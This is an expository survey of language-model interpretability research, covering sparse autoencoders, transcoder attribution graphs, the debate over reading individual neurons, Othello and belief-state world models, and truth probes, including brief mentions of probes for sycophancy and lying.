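The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to learn directions that can approximate any activation vector by combining only a few at a time. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with a long enough list of directions could copy x perfectly and find nothing meaningful. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking f. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger value gives fewer active features per token and a worse reconstruction.

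This loss doesn't measure meaning, so people or other language models name the features afterwards, by reading the passages that activate each one and checking which next tokens it makes more likely. Many features are easy to name, and Neuronpedia, a public library of them, hosts sets from Google DeepMind and Alibaba. But a plausible name is weak evidence of what a network has learned, because sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

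The formula for x̂ also assumes that concepts add up, and that a larger activation means more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026) challenges both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained one steering vector that pushed a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, pushed the model towards an unrelated one. These results show that a vector's effect at one strength is an unreliable guide to its effect at another, which matters because experiments often set features far outside their normal range. They don't show that a model's own features behave this oddly, because Hewitt optimised the vectors to do so.

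### From features to a diagram of one computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model. It doesn't explain how features there produce the features in later layers, because the MLPs in between are nonlinear. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder, it does this through a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

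Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If y_ℓ is the output of the MLP at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation, the training loss is

Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(k · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

Here a_i is the activation of feature i, ‖d_i‖ is the length of the vectors it writes, and λ and k are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off as it approaches 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of features in use.

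Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. To explain why the model produced one token on one prompt, the researchers build an attribution graph:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the transcoder's errors.
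2. Build a version of the replacement model for this prompt only. Hold the attention patterns fixed and add the errors back in, so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the first feature's activation times the weight between the two. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the total input to a feature is just the sum of these contributions.
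4. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Group features with similar roles by hand, and draw the groups as boxes with arrows between them.

### Dallas, and a rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

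In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph against the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they activated those features in the original prompt and inhibited the "Texas" features, the model produced "Sacramento".

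The swap is the strongest of this evidence because the two-step account predicts a specific new answer, and the model gave it. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for places that are not American states, they needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, so the mechanism seems to work better for states than for other places. The experiments support the two-step procedure for this prompt, but the direct connections suggest that it isn't the only one at work.

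The second case is a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

To test whether the model used its "rabbit" features, researchers suppressed them, and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features had promoted "like", which sets up a comparison, and without them the model moved towards phrasing that suited "habit".

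In another test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", trying this at different positions. The intervention changed the final word only when they applied it at the line break. This matters because steering hard enough towards a word might make a model output it anywhere. They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. It built sentences to fit the word, even when this broke the rhyme. For example, one poem about a bot named Claude continued "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

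A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore choose a word several tokens ahead and write towards it. How often it does so is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small part of what the model was doing.

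### What the diagrams leave out

Some of the missing computation is in the reconstruction error, which was 21.7% (normalised) for Haiku's transcoder. Graphs show this error as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace a path back past them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled capitals and spacing. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal.

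The replacement model may also reach the same answer as the original in a different way. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made using a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" steps. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up its representation of Copenhagen gradually, the graph doesn't show that.

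Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by changing activations in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over many layers. Some of the agreement in the case studies is also automatic, because the intervention method guarantees that certain features in earlier layers will respond as the graph predicts. The change in the model's answer to "Sacramento" is therefore better evidence than the weakening of the "Texas" features, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the answer.

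Holding the attention patterns fixed causes a different problem, because the graph can then show that information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model located the earlier "Sally". Researchers had already explained this for small models when they discovered induction heads. Similarly, when Haiku correctly picked 1945 from three options as the end of the Second World War, the graph did not explain how it recognised the right one. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) has begun to train transcoders that reproduce attention patterns, so far in GPT-2.

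Features may also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had narrower features. Grouping features by hand hides this problem but doesn't solve it, because someone has to decide for each prompt which features belong together.

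People can misname even narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues could check every arithmetic feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes in their own labels. They had taken one feature to mean that the answer ends in 5, when it actually detected the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They doubted that anyone could more accurately label dozens of slightly different features for refusing a request.

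### How much prediction quality is lost?

When researchers replace a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicts text less well. Papers often report this effect as "loss recovered". For example, if a model's loss is normally 2.0, but rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and to 12 with the activations deleted, the reconstruction recovers 98% of the difference between 12 and 2.0, even though it raises the loss by 10%.

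Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that such figures mislead because the last small reductions in loss are the hardest to achieve. He suggested converting the loss into training compute. Loss falls fairly regularly as training runs get larger, so one can estimate how much compute a model would need to reach a loss of 2.2. By this measure, he estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying a circuit would mean inserting several autoencoders at once, which could degrade the model further.

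In the replies, another researcher, leogao, agreed that comparing with deleted activations makes autoencoders look much too good. Neel Nanda found the point plausible but warned that it is hard to find the right curve for a given model, so the conversion is uncertain. The estimate is two years old, but it gives a better sense of scale than 98% does. Later methods have a similar gap. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their replacement for an 18-layer model without correcting its errors, it chose the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Adding the errors back restores the predictions but doesn't explain what the features missed.

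### The case for going back to neurons

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay that the field adopted these substitutes because of a mistake, and that most neurons are readable as they are.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in an image model called InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

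He also now sees InceptionV1's last layer differently, having once found almost no interpretable neurons there. When he trained the model with newer architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If superposition were the explanation, individual neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to unrelated things.

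Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might think the uses were arbitrary.

For language models, his main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related functions. He and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

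He says these numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single function. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and similar idioms in two languages could count as one function or two. The tools also make mistakes. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because one tool used only the preceding text. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Among strong activations in smaller samples, he estimates that the share without arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%. He included an overall score mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he asks people to treat it as a rough indication.

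The main weakness of the 90% figure is that it relies on a flexible notion of "related". Someone who knows how a neuron developed can see why "iy" and "do it yourself" belong together, but an explanation made after the fact can connect almost any two things. The figure would be more convincing if other people got a similar result using rules fixed beforehand.

### What other researchers found

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provided some support before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found earlier that transcoders clearly beat neurons in reconstruction, sparsity and automated ratings of interpretability. The results are compatible because they compare neurons against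 different methods, using different measures.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP is divided into many groups of neurons ("experts"), and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are truly polysemantic.

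They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron. A harder test was to guess a neuron's activation on each token. In passages where the neuron was highly active, replacing the real activations with the guesses undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that could be undone.

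*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to both a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about John, the author of a gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. However, making a model forget a fact usually meant changing many neurons, so a readable neuron is often only a small part of an explanation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

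The most direct challenge is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which extends Goodfire's test to 23 open models. For each one, inneratom-ai measured how many of the strongest neurons have to stay on for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, the share fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, for example, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose:

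| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Haiku's transcoder used about 235 features per token. The comparison with neurons is unfair because the features left a large error, while the neurons barely change the model's loss. But it shows that a diagram of readable neurons might be far too large for anyone to read. inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. This may not be true of the model Goodfire used, where routing depends less on what the token is.

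*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a position between the two sides. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where space is much scarcer, but not in MLP neurons, because having it everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, a researcher could interpret the neurons but would still struggle to work out how they are connected. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes this difficulty for features. Even perfect features have to interact, as neurons do, through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. As a result, two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which looks like part of a circuit but does nothing useful.

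### What would settle the disagreement

Cammarata's estimate needs a blind test. Raters would judge randomly sampled neurons mixed with autoencoder features from the same model and random directions, without knowing which was which. Before starting, they would set the threshold below which they ignore activations and define what counts as one job. If neurons scored well above random directions and about as well as features, there would be little reason to train a second network just to get readable parts. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim.

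The choice of text used for testing also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions that hold for ordinary text but fail on jailbreaks would be little help to someone worried about misuse.

Using the original neurons avoids reconstruction error, but the descriptions of those neurons can still be wrong. Tigges and colleagues measured the error in the descriptions for single neurons. The most informative experiment would replace many neurons at once. Someone would predict the activations of every neuron in a layer, and then in several layers, from the descriptions alone, run the model on the predictions, and convert the rise in loss into training compute, as Bushnaq did for autoencoders. If the result were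 close to the original model, Cammarata would be right in a much stronger sense than the 90% figure can show. If it were equivalent to a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, the descriptions would be leaving out most of what the model had learned, even if the neurons were still easy to name.

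## Do language models contain models of the world, and do they hold beliefs?

A diagram of features or neurons shows how parts of a network affect one another. We can also explain a network by what it represents about its subject matter, such as where the pieces stand on a board or whether a statement is true. Such a description can cover a lot of behaviour at once, so someone who knows that a network tracks the board can predict its moves in many positions without tracing a circuit for each.

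The phrase "world model" covers two abilities, and a system can have one without the other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes tracking the current state of the world from grasping a principle that connects many facts. For example, a sailor who knows where every planet will be tonight may know nothing about gravity. Most of the careful evidence on both abilities comes from small networks trained on worlds that the researchers built.

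### A board inside a network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs already on the board, and a single move can change several squares.

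In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. Each playable square was a token, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

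They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong. To find out whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then let the network finish its computation. They compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, which the network could not have learned from examples.

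Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear one by probing for whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Their linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate, while one for colour reached only 75%. The current player is black on odd moves and white on even ones, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its direction every turn. As with the rotated axes in distributed alignment search, the information was easy to read once researchers had chosen the right variables.

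The simpler encoding also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours", with 0.10 errors per position. They could also erase a disc with a vector for "empty".

The board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board still changed the moves as predicted in these positions, which suggests that the network uses more than one method at once. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and report that all seven learned the layout of the board.

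### Tracking what the text leaves uncertain

A list of Othello moves completely determines the board, but ordinary text leaves many relevant things uncertain, such as who committed the murder in a half-read detective story. The best possible predictor would assign a probability to each suspect and revise it with every clue.

Researchers call such a summary a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it as any function b of the text so far that is as useful as the text itself for predicting everything that follows:

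P(future | b) = P(future | text so far)

"Belief" is a technical term here that could apply even to a weather model. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers form belief states by training them on tokens generated by hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit tokens as they go.

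Their main example is a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two with probability 0.075. A predictor sees only the tokens.

Before the first letter, each state has a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next letter is B, the predictor should allow for a possible change of state, multiply each state's probability by how likely that state is to emit B, and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1.

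| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Probability of emitting B | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Belief after A, B (divide by the total, 0.163) | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The B has made state 2 the most likely, but the earlier A still counts for something. If the letters had come in the order B, A, the figures for states 1 and 2 would be the other way round, so a predictor that only counted letters would lose information. Shai and colleagues write the whole update as

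η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

Here η is the row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of how likely the process is to go from each state to each other state while emitting the letter x. Multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the entries.

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The beliefs that result from all possible sequences form a fractal, in which smaller copies of a pattern appear inside larger ones. This gave the researchers a specific shape to look for in the network. They recorded the 64 numbers in the trained network's final residual stream for every input, and used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the correct beliefs. The recorded activations formed the fractal when projected onto that plane.

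A regression on 64 numbers might produce the fractal by chance, so they ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In this example, however, the next-letter probabilities are enough to work out the belief, so any network that predicts well must carry that information to its last layer, and finding it there is not very surprising. A second, more informative process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two were equal. Here many different beliefs give the same prediction for the next bit and differ only in their predictions for later bits. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between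 the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched the differences in next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). Although trained only to predict the next token, the network therefore kept information that would matter later. The researchers could recover the full pattern only by combining all the layers.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these representations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did so on the three-letter network. They moved the decoded belief to a new point in the triangle and compared the network's next-letter probabilities with the ones that this belief implies. With ordinary regression, the edits barely changed the output. Ordinary regression weights a direction by its covariance with the belief, divided by how much the activations vary along it. A direction with almost no variation can therefore get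 a huge weight from a trace of correlation. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, adds a constant to the divisor:

weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ridge probe decoded beliefs slightly less accurately, but its error on the interventions was 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the ordinary probe. So the network does use the belief, although the most accurate probe found the wrong direction. Emneby and colleagues made their edits just before the output, so their results don't show how the network gets from one belief to the next. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention updates the belief by moving information within the triangle.

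These processes are far simpler than English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer by steering a language model along one of eight unrelated feature directions while it wrote ordinary prose. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on 400,000 of these documents. A probe on the new network identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

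Most of that success came from recognising the style of each state. The probe explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs, and it still explained 41% in a control network whose training text jumped between the eight states in any order. Jerpelea attributes the difference to knowledge of the ring. In support of this, the two networks scored the same on the part of each document before the first change, where that knowledge doesn't help. The result suggests that belief states can form in networks trained on realistic text, though a planted variable is much tidier than most of what readers must infer from a novel. Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a real model would have to compress it.

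### Good orbits, bad gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them.

Their test examines a network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule it tends to infer from a few examples. For a game such as Othello, the test works as follows:

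1. Choose a world model, which assigns a state to every input. In Othello, it assigns a board to every list of moves.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and train a copy of the network further on 100 labelled inputs.
3. Have the copy label new inputs, and repeat the process with other random labellings.
4. Check whether inputs with the same state get the same label, and whether inputs with different states often get different ones.

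If m(x) is the label that the copy gives to input x, and φ(x) is the state of x, the two scores are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures how well the network respects states, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both measures are needed, because a network that gave every input the same label would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any of them.

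For the orbits, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They used a version of the test for continuous states, in which the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network did badly, often treating similar states differently and different states alike. They also trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

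F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Its predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them returned a different one for each of five samples, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true states.

A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it depends on that mass, so the orbit alone may not have given the network enough information to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, so that only the distance varied. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network still failed in both tests. The strange formulas are weak evidence, since a search of this kind will return some formula for any set of bad predictions.

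The experiment shows that very accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law. The network may still have had some model of orbits, since Kepler's ellipses describe orbits well without involving force. The experiment also leaves open whether language models can learn physics. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 a list of positions with ten of the forces filled in, and the models mostly guessed the rest badly. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

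The Othello results are harder to interpret. A transformer that chose legal moves 99.9% of the time scored only 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. It was especially likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves, so Vafa and colleagues suggest that it tracks just enough of the board to find the legal moves. Yet learning to predict moves made the transformer much better at new tasks that depend on the board. For example, its accuracy at judging which colour had more discs rose from 75% to 96%.

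The random labels may explain the discrepancy. If a network stores the board square by square, as Nanda and colleagues found, two boards that differ by one disc have similar activations. A network trained on a few labels will then tend to give both boards the same label, even if it represents the difference between them. A low score is therefore good evidence that the network doesn't treat whole boards as its natural categories, but weak evidence that it has no representation of the board. Anyone who claims it has none would have to explain why editing the discs in its activations changes its moves to fit the edited board.

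### A log of a model's thoughts

Knowing which concepts are active in a model is often not enough to predict what it will do. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore argues that researchers should try to identify a model's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is raining. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability of 0.5.

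As a long-term goal, he proposes a "thought logging" system, which would take in the computational facts about an AI and list its attitudes as they change. In his simplified example of a chess player, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the action. A better log would also give the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes one thing arguably believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it, so he suggests listing only active or important attitudes.

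Chalmers counts the Othello probes as an early success because they decode propositions such as "there is a black disc on e4", and interventions support this interpretation. But each proposition needs its own probe, and training one requires knowing the right answers in advance. These probes also find only belief-like states, not goals. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody was looking for, but they rarely show how the concepts combine. Chalmers sees some promise in work by Feng and colleagues, who used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match names to countries. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

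Some critics object that AI systems have no minds and so cannot believe anything. Chalmers replies that researchers can study "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This lets the research go ahead without first settling whether AI systems have minds. But because such simple systems qualify, a claim that a language model believes something is only interesting if it means more than it would for a thermostat.

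### What a representation needs to count as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on settled questions that the model should be able to answer |
| Coherence | They respect logic and survive rewording, so that if "Paris is in France" comes out true, "Paris is not in France" comes out false |
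| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to choose its output, in the way that a belief would guide it |

No single condition is enough. Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with agreed answers, and on those questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. But what most Westerners believe may be roughly coherent too, so coherence may not distinguish it from the truth.

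The use condition is the hardest to test, because beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with goals. An honest speaker and a liar both do better with true beliefs but say opposite things. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which to take into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shifted the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model uses that representation.

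### How well do truth probes do?

A truth probe learns to separate true statements from false ones using the activations they produce in the model. The direction it finds is a natural candidate for a representation of belief.

These probes are accurate on simple facts. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a probe that researchers fitted on Qwen3-32B and then applied unchanged to 15 models that had received further training. Its median AUC on new statements was 0.96, where AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. But with a threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of false statements, the probe identified just half of the true ones.

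Negation is a good test of coherence, and early probes failed it badly. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, one method's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the result depends on the layer. Probes trained on positive statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified almost all negated statements, and they handled both kinds only in the middle layers.

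The method behind the probe in *Social Priors* suggests how a probe could be so consistently wrong. It treats the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is an average, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for positive statements and −1 for negated ones. The t_G term tracks truth in both kinds of sentence, while the t_P term changes sign under negation. A probe trained only on positive statements would learn the direction t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the truth direction is t_G − t_P, and the dot product of the two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_P is longer than t_G, this product is negative, and the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. A network might produce this pattern if its early layers associate "Paris" with "capital of France" before they process the "not".

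Researchers can avoid this by including negations in the training data. Probes also generalize to some more complex sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B worked for statements joined by "and", and somewhat less well for those joined by "or".

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's data in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. A probe for "expectation-inverted lying" had an AUC of about 0.28, so it tended to rank falsehoods above truths. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other types in base models than in chat models, which suggests that post-training makes the representation of sycophancy less similar to the others.

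Training on all the datasets at once did produce a direction that worked for every one of them. This shows that the model's activations allow for a common direction, but it isn't enough to establish a uniform representation. Such a representation is meant to let us read beliefs on subjects where nobody has labelled the answers, so a better test would be to leave out one type of dishonesty entirely, train the probe on the rest, and see whether it detects the omitted type.

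Tests of whether a model uses what a probe finds have mostly asked it to label statements as true or false. That task is so close to what the probe measures that an edit may change the model's answer without changing anything it would use in other tasks, as may have happened in the earlier Gemma experiment. Chalmers discusses a more demanding case, in which researchers edited a model to output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as it should if it believed the tower was there. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower.

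A truth probe may also be measuring something close to truth, such as how plausible a statement sounds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises this possibility about its own probe, but also provides some evidence against it. The study compared falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods that they didn't, and found that the direction separating the two groups was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. At least in this case, the activations represented whether a statement was widely believed differently from whether it was true.

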